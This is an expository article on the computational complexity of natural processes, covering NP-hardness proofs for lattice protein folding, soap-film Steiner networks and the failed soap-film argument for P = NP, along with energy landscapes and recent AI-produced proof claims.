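# Computational complexity of protein folding, spin glasses and other natural processes

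## What it means for a physical problem to be computationally hard

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. It developed around problems in scheduling, routing and logic, and since the early 1980s researchers have also applied it to nature. They usually ask which arrangement of a system's parts has the least energy, and have studied this question for soap films, protein chains, disordered magnets, strands of RNA and DNA, and the electrons in a molecule. For each of these systems, researchers have proved that, in some standard model, no fast general method finds the answer unless a widely held mathematical belief is false.

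Proteins are the best-known case. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins work only once the chain has folded into a particular shape, the native state. Ngo and Marks (1991), in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, proved that minimising two typical formulas for the energy of such a chain is NP-hard, which means roughly that no method is both fast and right for every chain the formulas allow. Other researchers proved the same for simplified chains on a lattice. Yet real chains fold, some in microseconds and others in milliseconds or seconds (Dill and MacCallum, 2012, *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*). Either molecules fold by a method that computer scientists lack, or folding a real protein is a different problem from the one proved hard.

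### Energy landscapes, temperature and free energy

The energy landscape of a system assigns an energy to every possible arrangement of its parts. It is like a mountainous country where each location is one arrangement and the height of the ground is its energy. The lowest point is the ground state. A local minimum is a hollow with higher ground on every side, and a barrier is the pass that leads out of it. Scott Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* gives the example of a rock in a mountain crevice, which could reach a lower place by first rolling uphill, though we don't see rocks do this.

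Heat gives the parts of the system random kicks, which can carry it over a barrier. The kicks have a typical energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that converts temperature into energy. The time it takes the system to cross a barrier of height B grows roughly as e^(B/kT). A barrier of 10 kT multiplies the wait by about 22,000, and a barrier of 20 kT by nearly 500 million. A moderate difference in barrier height can therefore determine whether the system leaves a hollow at once or, in practice, never leaves it.

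Given unlimited time, a system visits all its arrangements and spends time in each in proportion to e^(−E/kT), where E is the arrangement's energy. Suppose an energy landscape has a narrow pit with one arrangement of energy 0 and a broad basin with 1,000 arrangements of energy 5. When kT is 1, the basin has a total weight of 1,000 × e^(−5), or about 6.7, and the pit has a weight of 1, so the system spends 87% of its time in the basin. At half that temperature, it spends 96% of its time in the pit.

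Free energy expresses this trade in one number, F = E − TS, where the entropy S is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. At the higher temperature, the basin's free energy is 5 − 6.9 = −1.9, below the pit's 0, but at the lower temperature it is about +1.5, above the pit's. Dill and MacCallum write that a protein in water tends towards its lowest free energy, and that the folded shape has to make up for the large amount of entropy the chain loses when it stops moving freely.

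### Easy to check, hard to find

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k. Computer scientists treat this as the working definition of "fast". The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows a fast way to find one.

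Bin packing shows the difference between checking a solution and finding one. The input is a list of item sizes, a number of bins and the capacity of each bin, and the question is whether all the items fit. Take items of sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and two bins of capacity 10. Putting a 4 and two 3s in each bin works, as a few additions confirm. The obvious way to look for a packing is to take the largest items first and put each into the first bin with room. This fails because both 4s go into the first bin, leaving a gap of 2 that nothing fills, and only three of the 3s fit in the second. With six items, one can try all 64 ways of dividing them between the two bins. With sixty items there are more than 10^18 ways, but checking a proposed packing still takes only about sixty additions.

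However, a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. Ngo and Marks devote an appendix to the mistake of assuming that it does, which they found behind the common belief that protein structure prediction is intractable. They compare two network problems: finding a route that travels along every link exactly once, and finding a circuit that visits every junction exactly once. Both have exponentially many candidate routes, but Euler found a fast method for the first in the eighteenth century, and nobody has found one for the second.

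Computer scientists show that a problem is hard by using a reduction, a fast translation that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B whose answer gives the answer to the original. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook identified the first NP-complete problem, satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. According to Richard Karp's *P Versus NP*, the technique he introduced in a 1972 paper has linked thousands of problems from science, engineering and commerce in this way. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give polynomial-time methods for all of them.

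For a physical system, a reduction means designing a molecule or a magnet whose lowest-energy arrangement encodes the solution to a puzzle. Ngo and Marks started from the puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is bin packing with two bins and no room to spare. They designed chains that reach zero energy only if such a split exists.

NP consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system has any arrangement with energy at or below some threshold. Given such an arrangement, one can usually confirm a "yes" by computing its energy. Confirming that an arrangement is the ground state also requires ruling out every arrangement with lower energy, so authors tend to call the search for a ground state NP-hard and reserve "NP-complete" for the threshold question. For electrons, even the threshold check may require a quantum computer, and the class QMA takes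 the place of NP.

### What an NP-hardness proof covers

NP-hardness applies to an infinite family of inputs, not to a single protein, because a program could simply print the right answer for any one input. Narrowing the family can remove the hardness. For example, finding a large group of mutually linked points in a network is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Ngo and Marks similarly concluded that an efficient method for minimising the energy of proteins, if one exists, must exploit some property of proteins that the artificial chains they studied lack.

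A proof that a family of problems is NP-hard concerns the worst inputs in that family. The simplex algorithm, a standard tool for industrial planning, takes exponential time on its worst inputs but routinely solves problems with thousands of variables. Aaronson similarly observes that the known search methods for satisfiability solve some instances quickly and get stuck on others. A claim of average-case hardness is stronger. It means that fast algorithms fail on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution, such as magnets whose interactions are set by coin tosses. NP-hardness does not imply this, and the answer can change with the distribution. When Ngo and Marks wrote, they saw no theory of average-case complexity comparable to the theory of NP-completeness. Average-case theory has since grown a great deal, especially for random problems like those of disordered magnets.

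The theory also describes how running time grows with the size of a system, not how long a system of a given size takes. For n = 100, methods that take n^3, 2^√n and 2^n steps need a million, about a thousand and about 10^30 steps respectively. The 2^√n method is the fastest at this size even though it is not polynomial, but by n = 10,000 it needs about 10^30 steps and the n^3 method only 10^12. A theorem about growth therefore cannot by itself settle whether a chain of 300 amino acids is too long to handle in practice. Size also has to be defined. Ngo and Marks measured it by the number of bonds that can twist to several equally good angles, not by the length of the chain.

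Most such proofs concern exact answers, and an approximate answer can be easier to find. The largest-first rule that failed on the six items uses at most 11/9 of the minimum number of bins, plus 4, so where 900 bins would do it needs no more than 1,104. For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities with arbitrary distances between them, a fast method that guarantees a tour within any fixed multiple of the best would prove that P equals NP. If true, the Unique Games Conjecture would make it NP-hard, for many more problems, to improve even slightly on the approximations that a standard technique already gives (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In October 2026, OpenAI released a claimed proof of the conjecture, written by one of its AI models, with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. Aaronson was fairly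 sure that it was a proof, though hardly anyone had yet understood it.

Approximating the lowest energy is only partly useful for molecules. Two quite different folds may have nearly the same energy, so a fold within 1% of the lowest energy can have entirely the wrong shape.

### The unproved assumption

All of this assumes that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. If they were the same, every NP-complete problem could be solved in polynomial time. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96% in November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% that autumn and then raised it by a point, each time after claims of proofs by AI systems.

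The drop came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It holds that satisfiability takes exponential time even for formulas whose clauses have three variables. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a faster algorithm, the technology site Enter.co reported in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The new algorithm's running time is subexponential, like 2^√n in the comparison above, but not polynomial. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean check covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but one that still suffices to refute the hypothesis. Two of the hypothesis's originators, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, undertook to organise an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. A month later, Aaronson was calling the result a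 refutation. If the result stands, NP-hardness results are unaffected, but claims that some ground-state search "takes exponential time" lose their support where they relied on the hypothesis.

The rise came from an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the same sum of products as the determinant, which is quick to compute, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no procedure built from additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that Anthropic's proof passed a Lean check but that, according to its documentation, no human mathematician had checked it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that P versus NP itself remained open in early December.

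### Three tasks under the name of prediction

"Predicting" a physical system can mean finding its ground state, which is the task in most hardness proofs. This task depends only on the system's energy landscape, not on its starting arrangement, its temperature or the time available.

The problem can also be to find the state that the system actually reaches. This state depends on where the system starts and how long it runs, and it may be a local minimum far above the ground state. Finding it only requires following the system's path, so it doesn't matter whether a lower state exists elsewhere. One can try to simulate the process step by step, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis a computer can do so for any physical process with only polynomial slowdown. Biologists usually want this state because it is the one that functions in a cell. Ken Dill noted in *Folding proteins* (1993)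 that some experiments had found proteins whose active form may not be the one with the lowest free energy. Ngo and Marks also distinguished the two tasks, limiting their theorem to algorithms and leaving open how it relates to the behaviour of molecules.

A chemist who wants to know what fraction of the molecules in a flask are folded at body temperature needs an equilibrium average over all arrangements. This average comes from the partition function, Z, which is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over every arrangement. Dividing one arrangement's term by Z gives its probability, and −kT ln Z is the free energy of the whole system.

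Computing Z exactly is at least as hard as finding the lowest energy, because the lowest energy can be calculated from Z at a low enough temperature. Suppose all energies are whole numbers, the lowest is E₀, and the system has at most 2^n arrangements. The ground state contributes e^(−E₀/kT) to the sum, and all the arrangements together contribute at most 2^n times as much, so −kT ln Z lies between E₀ − n kT ln 2 and E₀. If the temperature is low enough that n kT ln 2 is less than 1, rounding −kT ln Z up to a whole number gives E₀.

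Computing a thermal average is sometimes far harder than finding a lowest-energy arrangement. Imagine a network with two kinds of site, where every link joins unlike sites and each molecule covers two linked sites. A fast algorithm can find a way to cover every site exactly once, if one exists. If all complete coverings have the same energy, the partition function counts them, and that count is the permanent of a table of 0s and 1s. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent of such a table is NP-hard in general. The count is easy to compute for some networks, including flat ones such as a square grid.

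A protein that folds in a millisecond has moved from some initial state to some final state. Such fast folding would conflict with the theorem of Ngo and Marks only if the final state were always the ground state and if chains designed to encode a hard computational problem folded just as fast.

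## Soap films and the shortest network between pegs

When two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped into soapy water and lifted out, a film of flat strips connects the pegs. Seen from above, the strips form a network of straight lines. A soap film's energy is proportional to its area, and because the gap between the plates is the same everywhere, its area is proportional to the length of the network. The lowest-energy film that connects all the pegs therefore forms the shortest network between them.

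Mathematicians call the search for this network the Steiner tree problem, after the nineteenth-century geometer Jakob Steiner. The network may have junctions away from the pegs, and these can shorten it. For three pegs at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, two of the sides make a network of length 2, but three strips meeting in the centre have a total length of √3, or about 1.73. Without extra junctions, a computer can quickly find the shortest set of direct links between thousands of pegs.

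### Why the film shortens, and where it stops

Surface tension pulls a soap film away from a peg wherever two strips leave the peg at less than 120° to each other. Botelho, Zampirolli and Batista (2020) calculated this angle in *An Evolver program for weighted Steiner trees*. If two strips of length 1 leave a peg at an angle of 2α, and their meeting point slides a distance t from the peg along the line midway between them, a third strip of length t connects that point to the peg. The total length becomes t + 2√(1 + t² − 2t cos α). At t = 0 this length changes at a rate of 1 − 2 cos α, which is negative only if α is less than 60°, so the film shortens only if the angle between the strips, 2α, is less than 120°. The film comes to rest when three strips meet at each junction, at 120° to one another.

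Many different networks can meet this condition. A network on n pegs has at most n − 2 junctions, and with that many it has 2n − 3 strips. Another peg can join any of these strips, and each choice gives a new layout. Three pegs therefore allow 1 layout, four allow 3, five allow 15 and ten allow 2,027,025, although many of these cannot have 120° angles throughout for a given set of pegs. Cyril Isenberg had described the soap film in *American Scientist* as an analogue computer. In an exchange of letters in the same magazine (Taylor and Isenberg, 1977), the mathematician Jean Taylor pointed out that one can list all the candidates, and that the difficulty is to find the shortest.

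### The proof that the problem is hard

Garey, Graham and Johnson gave the reduction in *Some NP-Complete Geometric Problems*. They started from the puzzle of deciding whether, given a list of sets of three numbers from 1 to 3n, some of the sets together contain every number exactly once. For the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, because the first and third together contain each number from 1 to 6 exactly once.

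Garey and colleagues translated each such puzzle into an arrangement of pegs. Most of the pegs stand in long, closely spaced rows that a shortest network has to follow, but the network can bridge the gaps between rows in several ways. Each set becomes a structure with three towers, whose heights are the set's three numbers. A network represents a choice of sets, and each chosen set needs a special kind of bridge at the top of each of its towers. The length limit allows exactly one such bridge at each height from 1 to 3n, so a network within the limit exists exactly when some choice of sets uses every number once.

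They gave this proof in full for distances along a street grid and sketched a similar one for straight-line distances. The length of a straight-line network is a sum of square roots, and they knew of no way to compare such a sum with a whole number in polynomial time. They therefore proved NP-completeness for distances rounded up to whole numbers, and claimed only NP-hardness for exact distances.

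The proofs use very large arrangements of pegs. Under the formulas for the street-grid version, the three-set puzzle above becomes more than 600,000 pegs, though Garey and colleagues chose a construction that was easy to describe rather than small. Nobody has tested a soap film on anything like this. NP-hardness cannot explain why a film misses the shortest network between four pegs, since a person can solve that case by hand.

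### Four pegs at the corners of a rectangle

Four pegs at the corners of a square have two shortest networks, both shown in ThatsMaths' *The Steiner Minimal Tree* (2015). Each has two junctions joined by a strip, which is horizontal in one network and vertical in the other. If the square's sides have length 1, each network has length 1 + √3.

Stretching the square into a rectangle of 1.5 by 1 gives the two networks different lengths. In one network, the middle strip runs parallel to the long sides. Each of its four arms is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 long and the middle strip is 0.92 long, for a total of 1.5 + √3 ≈ 3.23. In the other network, the middle strip runs parallel to the short sides. Each arm is 0.87 long and the middle strip is 0.13 long, for a total of 1 + 1.5√3 ≈ 3.60.

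Every junction in both networks has angles of 120°, so both are local minima, and the film can settle in the second even though it is about 11% longer than the first. Two short sides and one long side of the rectangle connect all the pegs with a length of 3.5, so the computer method that uses only direct links would find a shorter network than this one.

To reach the shorter network, the film's two junctions have to merge into a single crossing and then separate in the other direction. At the crossing, the strips lie along the diagonals and have a total length of 2√3.25 ≈ 3.606. That is only 0.0075 more than the length of the second network, but thermal motion can't stretch the film even that far. If the rectangle measures 7.5 cm by 5 cm and the plates are 2 cm apart, the film needs about 7.5 square millimetres of extra area. At a typical surface tension for soapy water, this takes about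 4 × 10⁻⁷ joules, or roughly 10^14 kT at room temperature. Even a barrier of 20 kT is hard to cross by thermal motion.

The longer film is therefore metastable, meaning it lasts because an energy barrier separates it from a lower-energy state. A draught can still push it over the barrier. Botelho and colleagues describe a similar rectangle in which blowing softly along the middle strip switches the film to its other network.

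A soap film's state can depend on its history. In an experiment reported by APS Physics, a news site of the American Physical Society, researchers slowly changed the dimensions of a wire frame shaped like a triangular prism. The soap film in the frame switched between two shapes, and the point where it switched depended on the shape it had started in.

### A proof of P = NP from soap films

The boldest claim for soap films came from Bringsjord and Taylor (2004), in *P=NP*. Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argued from four premises:

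1. If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves the Steiner tree problem in polynomial time, then P = NP.
2. An ordinary physical process, the forming of a soap film, solves the physical version of the problem in polynomial time.
3. If such a process solves it in polynomial time, a physical computer can too, because the universe is itself a vast computer.
4. If a physical computer can solve it in polynomial time, so can a Turing machine.

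If all four premises are true, P equals NP. The first follows from the definition of NP-completeness, and the fourth is hard to dispute. The third is close to the extended Church–Turing thesis and is plausible for something as ordinary as soapy water.

The second premise is false. Bringsjord and Taylor supported it by counting a number of steps proportional to n for fitting n pegs, plus two for dipping the plates and lifting them out. They left out the time the film needs to settle, and they assumed, citing "Single-electron majority logic circuits", that it settles in the shortest network.

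They expected some readers to doubt that the film would still find the shortest network as more pegs were added, so they argued by induction that if it does so for n pegs, the same physical principles should produce the shortest network for n + 1. But the film succeeds with three pegs because only one stable network exists. A fourth peg can add a second stable network, as the rectangle shows, so success with three pegs doesn't guarantee success with four.

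They fell back on the claim that, even if the laws of physics make the film fail at some number of pegs, success is surely still physically possible. This claim contradicts itself if the laws cause the failure. A film can settle in the shortest network on a particular dip, but the proof requires one process that succeeds for every set of pegs.

Bringsjord and Taylor also argued that if P does not equal NP, some physical processes must do things that no computer can. This conclusion depends on the same false premise. Botelho and colleagues imitate the film with a 183-line program, which starts from direct links between pegs and pulls junctions away from the sharp corners. Like the film, the program does not always find the shortest network.

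### Experiments with real films

While computer scientists were discussing the proof in an online newsgroup, Craig Feinstein offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which a soap film missed the shortest network. Aaronson looked for one, found none, and did the experiment himself. He bought two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, painted grid points on them, and used suction cups to attach inch-long pieces of thin copper rod as pegs. He took the peg positions from a public collection of test problems, concentrating on those with 3 to 7 pegs. He then dipped the plates in a tub of water and liquid oil soap.

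With 3 or 4 pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but it did so less reliably with more pegs. Dipping the same pegs again could produce an entirely different network, and some films did not connect all the pegs. Others began as a poor network and slowly relaxed towards a better one. Even with 4 or 5 pegs this could take around ten seconds, and Aaronson expected it to take longer with more.

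Aaronson's test was informal, and he did not report how many times he dipped the plates or how often the film succeeded. He acknowledged that defenders of soap films could blame misplaced pegs or interference from his hands. He thought the small triangular bubbles that sometimes formed at junctions were harder to explain away, because a shortest network never contains a closed loop. Ouyang (2006) wrote in *Approaching P=NP* that nobody had yet done rigorous experiments on the question, and that standards for them would be difficult to establish.

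Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008) did a more careful study in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*. They placed six pegs at the corners of a regular hexagon with one-inch sides, set the plates 1 cm apart, and repeated the experiment with pegs of four different diameters. The shortest network connecting the pegs consists of five of the hexagon's six sides, for a total length of five inches.

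With the thinnest pegs, 0.32 mm across, the film formed either the shortest network or one of two longer ones, with lengths of √27 ≈ 5.20 and √28 ≈ 5.29, which are 4% and 6% above the minimum. With 0.80 mm pegs, longer networks appeared as well. The most common one had a length of 1 + √19 ≈ 5.36, about 7% above the minimum. Pegs of 2.60 mm and 4.48 mm produced networks with no junctions away from the pegs. In all, Dutta and colleagues catalogued 12 networks with lengths of up to 6.

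Dutta and colleagues did not tally their dips, so their study shows which networks a film can settle into but not how often it finds the shortest one. The thicker pegs also change the problem. The researchers noted that a very slight disturbance at one corner would turn some of the new networks into others, and suggested that the thickness of the pegs might be holding those networks in place. Even with the finest pegs, which come closest to the mathematical problem, the film sometimes missed the shortest network.

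The study also suggests that trapped air caused Aaronson's triangles. When Dutta and colleagues drew the plates gently out of a solution without bubbles, closed loops never formed. The triangles are therefore probably weaker evidence than Aaronson thought, but his other results do not depend on them.

### Could a film succeed in principle?

Soap films can fail to find the shortest network even without experimental error. The calculation for the rectangle assumes that the pegs are perfect points and that nothing disturbs the film, yet the film can still settle into either of two networks. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), attributing such failures to experimental error alone led many people to believe that classical mechanics could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

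Aaronson gave a similar reply to readers who accepted his results but said he had not shown that soap films fail "in principle". If "in principle" means obeying the equations of classical physics, he wrote, then the claim that films avoid local minima is demonstrably false, as it would be for a rock in a crevice.

Shaking the plates or blowing on the strips may well help a film reach the shortest network when there are only four pegs. With many pegs, someone has to decide which junctions to switch, and a switch that shortens one part of the network may rule out a better arrangement elsewhere. Shaking at random avoids that decision, but it is still a search through the possible networks, with no guarantee of finding the shortest in polynomial time.

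Controlling how the film forms can also help. In *Simulation of Wet Film Evolution and the Euclidean Steiner Problem*, Šaltenis (1999) simulated a film containing liquid. The film starts as a loose band around the outermost pegs and tightens as the outside pressure rises. The average computing time grew almost in proportion to the number of pegs, but Šaltenis did not report how often the final network was the shortest. For some symmetrical arrangements, the simulation also reached a "dead point", where a small rise in pressure left no stable film nearby. This happened more often with more pegs.

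If a procedure of this kind always found the shortest network in polynomial time, and a computer could simulate it with only polynomial slowdown, Bringsjord and Taylor's second premise would be true and P would equal NP. Anyone who believes that P and NP differ should therefore expect every such procedure to fail or take more than polynomial time for some sets of pegs.

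## Protein chains on a lattice: the NP-hardness proofs

A protein's energy depends on forces among thousands of atoms and the water around them, so researchers who want to prove theorems about folding replace the protein with a simpler chain. During the 1990s, they proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard for a series of these models, gradually removing the most artificial features of the early ones.

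### The HP model

Ken Dill introduced the hydrophobic-polar model, or HP model, in 1985. It distinguishes amino acids only by whether they are hydrophobic, and avoid water, or polar, and mix with it. The model represents a protein as a string of H and P beads. A fold places the beads on the points of a lattice, usually a square grid in two dimensions or a cubic grid in three. Consecutive beads must sit on neighbouring points, and no two beads may share a point. Mathematicians call such a path a self-avoiding walk.

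Two H beads form a contact if they sit on neighbouring points but are not consecutive in the chain. Each contact lowers the energy by 1 and nothing else affects it, so a ground state is a fold with as many contacts as possible. Such folds tend to gather the H beads into a core.

*Lattice Protein Folding with Variational Annealing* (Khandoker, Inack and Hibat-Allah, 2025) uses the chain PHHPHHPH as an example. On a square grid, this chain has 272 possible shapes, not counting rotations and reflections. If the beads are numbered from 1 to 8, the H beads are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step along the chain changes colour, so an even-numbered bead can touch only odd-numbered ones. This leaves four possible contacts between H beads that aren't neighbours in the chain: 2–5, 3–6, 3–8 and 5–8.

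No fold makes more than two of them. Beads 3 and 5 are both attached to bead 4, and when the chain turns at bead 4, these three beads occupy three corners of a small square. Bead 2 can touch bead 5 only from the fourth corner. Bead 6 can touch bead 3 only from that corner, and bead 8 needs it to touch both 3 and 5. Since only one bead can sit there, the best possible energy is −2. An S-shaped fold reaches it, with contacts 2–5 and 5–8:

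```
    H8--P7
        |
P4--H5--H6
|
H3--H2--P1
```

Other folds have the same energy but different contacts, such as 3–6 and 5–8, so this chain has no unique ground state.

The best fold of a chain can also change when the chain grows. On the square grid, an H bead in the middle of a chain has two neighbouring points free for contacts, and an H bead at the end has three. Kjos-Hanssen (2025) used this difference in *Concatenative nonmonotonicity and optimal links in HP protein folding models* to refute a conjecture that lengthening a chain never worsens its best energy. One of his chains has 26 beads, six of them H, including both ends. Its H beads can form a two-by-three rectangle with seven contacts, but after a P bead is added to each end, the chain can have at most six. A program that builds a fold bead by bead therefore can't rely on the best fold of the first part still being available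 once the rest is attached.

### Hardness from made-to-order molecules

Ngo and Marks used a chain that looks more realistic than the HP model's. It is made of carbon atoms whose bonds point in the same directions as those in diamond. Part of the chain can rotate around a bond, with three preferred angles. In their construction, the designer chooses for each bond whether one angle is best, which keeps the chain extended, or all three are equally good.

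The chain encodes the puzzle of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 3 and 2, Ngo and Marks fix the two ends of the chain so far apart that it can only just span the gap. Every second bond has to point along the chain's overall direction. The six bonds in between can each lean one of two ways, say left or right. The chain can change its lean only at the bonds with three equally good angles, and these bonds divide the leaning bonds into runs of 1, 3 and 2. To reach the required endpoint, three bonds have to lean left and three right. The run of 3 must therefore lean one way and the runs of 1 and 2 the other, which solves the puzzle.

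Ngo and Marks then expressed this geometry as an energy formula that adds up penalties for stretching bonds, bending the angles between them, and rotating them away from a preferred angle. The formula also includes forces between distant atoms, but the construction sets them to zero. A fold has zero energy only if it incurs no penalties, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. To prove NP-hardness for chains with free ends as well, they added a second stretch of chain, the "scaffolding", which has only one zero-energy shape, and a few forces that hold the two ends of the puzzle section at the right distances from it.

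These chains differ from proteins in several ways. The designer can adjust each bond separately and switch off most of the forces between atoms. Two parts of the puzzle section can pass through the same place. The chains can also be extremely long, because each number in the puzzle becomes a run of that many bonds. A list of 100 30-digit numbers would need a molecule of about 10^32 carbon atoms, weighing about 2,500 tonnes.

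The length matters because a computer can solve these puzzle chains in time polynomial in the number of atoms, by listing all the places the chain could have reached after each bond. The problem is hard only if one measures its size by the number of bonds with a choice of angle, as Ngo and Marks did. They recognised that chain length might be a better measure for later work.

Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the lowest free energy conformation of a protein is an NP-hard problem*, proved NP-hardness for a lattice model in which beads can attract or repel one another in many different ways. They could use this freedom in the proof to encode a puzzle. The HP model is a special case of theirs, but a special case can be easier than the general problem, so their theorem did not settle whether folding in the HP model is NP-hard. Fraenkel (1993), in *Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved NP-hardness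 for a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional model. However, his construction used a network, in which a site can have bonds to more than two others, rather than a single chain.

*Robust Proofs of NP-Hardness for Protein-Folding* (Hart and Istrail, 1997) extended the hardness results to general lattices and a broad class of energy formulas, so they do not depend on one particular lattice or energy formula. The extended results still did not cover chains with only two kinds of bead.

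*On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, 1998) credits Paterson and Przytycka with an NP-hardness proof for chains in which each kind of bead sticks only to its own kind and the number of kinds is unlimited. Nayak, Sinclair and Zwick had by then reduced the number to a fixed but very large one, whereas real proteins use twenty kinds of amino acid. With unlimited kinds, a proof can effectively label each bead with the partner it should meet. In the HP model, any H bead can pair with any other that the chessboard rule allows, so a proof has to control the fold through the shape of the core.

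### Packing H beads into a cube

Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved the three-dimensional case NP-complete in *Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-Hydrophilic (HP) Model is NP-Complete* (1998). Their proof starts from a version of bin packing in which the items must fill every bin exactly.

Berger and Leighton's chain contains exactly n³ H beads, for some whole number n. A cube of n × n × n points has 3n²(n − 1) neighbouring pairs, more than any other set of n³ points on the lattice. The sequence determines how many of these pairs are consecutive in the chain, and the rest are contacts. Berger and Leighton set the energy threshold at the number of contacts in the cube, so a fold meets the threshold only if the H beads fill such a cube.

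Every P bead then lies outside the cube. An interior H bead has six H neighbours, so it can't be next to a P in the chain. In a segment PHP, the H bead has two neighbours outside the cube, so it must lie on an edge or at a corner. In a segment PHHP, each H bead has at least one neighbour outside, so both lie on the surface. Once the PHP segments have filled all the edges, the PHHP segments have to go on the flat faces.

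The sequence can therefore control where parts of the chain go, even though all H beads are alike. Berger and Leighton used this control to build walls on the surface of the cube that mark off bins of equal capacity. Other stretches of the chain represent the items, and larger items need more space. If the packing puzzle has a solution, the items fit between the walls and the rest of the chain can complete the cube. Otherwise, at least one item does not fit, the cube is imperfect, and the energy stays above the threshold. Since one can check a proposed fold by counting its contacts, the threshold question is NP-complete.

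For K bins of capacity B, the construction sets q to twice the larger of K and the cube root of B, with the cube root rounded up. The cube has side n = q(2q + 1) + 2. With two bins of capacity 4, q is 4 and n is 38, so the chain has 38³ = 54,872 H beads, plus its P beads. Of the H beads, 440 lie on the cube's edges and corners, 7,776 elsewhere on its faces, and 46,656 in the interior.

The chain for a puzzle with two bins of capacity 4 is already longer than almost any protein, though anyone can solve that puzzle at a glance. Typical proteins have a few hundred amino acids, and titin, a giant muscle protein, has about 35,000. The six items of sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 with two bins of capacity 10 become a chain with 512,000 H beads. A hundred bins require at least 5 × 10^14 H beads.

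Short chains may still be hard to fold. Berger and Leighton needed a construction they could prove correct, and a smaller one may exist. But their theorem does not show that any chain as long as a typical protein is hard to fold.

### Laying strings side by side in a square

Crescenzi and colleagues independently proved that the two-dimensional problem is NP-complete. They started from the Hamilton cycle problem, which is to find a circuit that visits every junction in a network exactly once. The first version of their proof is the easiest to follow. It involves folding many separate strings and finding a route with a fixed start and end instead of a closed circuit.

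Crescenzi and colleagues assign each junction of the network a codeword, a sequence of 0s and 1s from a code by Luca Trevisan. In a network of n junctions, the codewords of two junctions differ in 3.5n places if the junctions are linked and in 4n places if they are not. Each junction is then represented by many identical strings. The middle of each string is mostly H beads, with two copies of the codeword written into it as a pattern of H and P beads, and there are long tails of P beads on both sides.

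In the intended fold, the strings lie side by side and their middles form a large square. Crescenzi and colleagues measure the energy by counting losses, the places where an H bead has a P bead or an empty point beside it. Neighbours along the chain do not count. If no string starts or ends with an H bead, fewer losses mean more contacts.

Two strings for the same junction match, so they cause no losses. Where the strings for one junction meet those for another, each difference between the codewords causes a loss. Each string contains its codeword twice, so there are 7n losses at that meeting if the junctions are linked and 8n if they are not. The total is limited to 7n(n − 1) losses, so the strings have to follow a route that uses a link at each of its n − 1 steps. With four junctions, for example, the limit is 84 losses, and a route with one missing link has 88.

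Most of the proof rules out alternative folds. Crescenzi and colleagues show that in any fold with so few losses, the H beads must very nearly form the intended square, and nearly all strings must cross it from top to bottom. They then join the strings into one chain with long loops of P beads. On a flat grid these loops can't cross one another, so the final proof uses special networks in which the loops and the route never interfere. In three dimensions the loops can pass over one another, and a variant of the proof works without this restriction.

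The two-dimensional construction is even larger than the cube. It needs 180n^14 strings, or about 48 billion for a network of four junctions, and the square of mostly H beads is then 48 billion points wide. The size still grows polynomially with n, which is enough for a reduction.

The two groups that discussed what their theorems meant for real molecules disagreed. Crescenzi and colleagues assumed that proteins reach their lowest energy, and saw their theorem as a sharper version of the old puzzle of how a chain finds one fold so quickly among so many. Unger and Moult concluded that natural folding can't be a search for the global minimum, and offered an explanation of why many proteins might reach it anyway. Unger and Moult's conclusion fits the theorems better, because the theorems concern methods that are correct for every chain, and a real protein only has to fold its own chain.

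### Approximate folds

*Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal*, a 1995 paper by Hart and Sorin Istrail, gave the first approximation methods with a performance guarantee for the HP model. Nobody had yet proved the model NP-hard, though Hart and Istrail conjectured that it was.

Their method uses the chessboard rule, under which every contact joins an even-numbered H bead to an odd-numbered one. Suppose the even-numbered H beads are rarer, and there are X of them. On the square lattice, each has at most two contacts, except that a bead at the end of the chain can have a third, so the best fold has at most about 2X contacts.

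The method bends the chain at a point where one side has at least X/2 even H beads and the other has at least X/2 odd ones. It places these beads in two facing columns and loops the stretches of chain between them out of the way. This gives about X/2 contacts, a quarter of the upper limit. For X = 100, the method guarantees about 50 contacts, while the best fold could have up to about 200.

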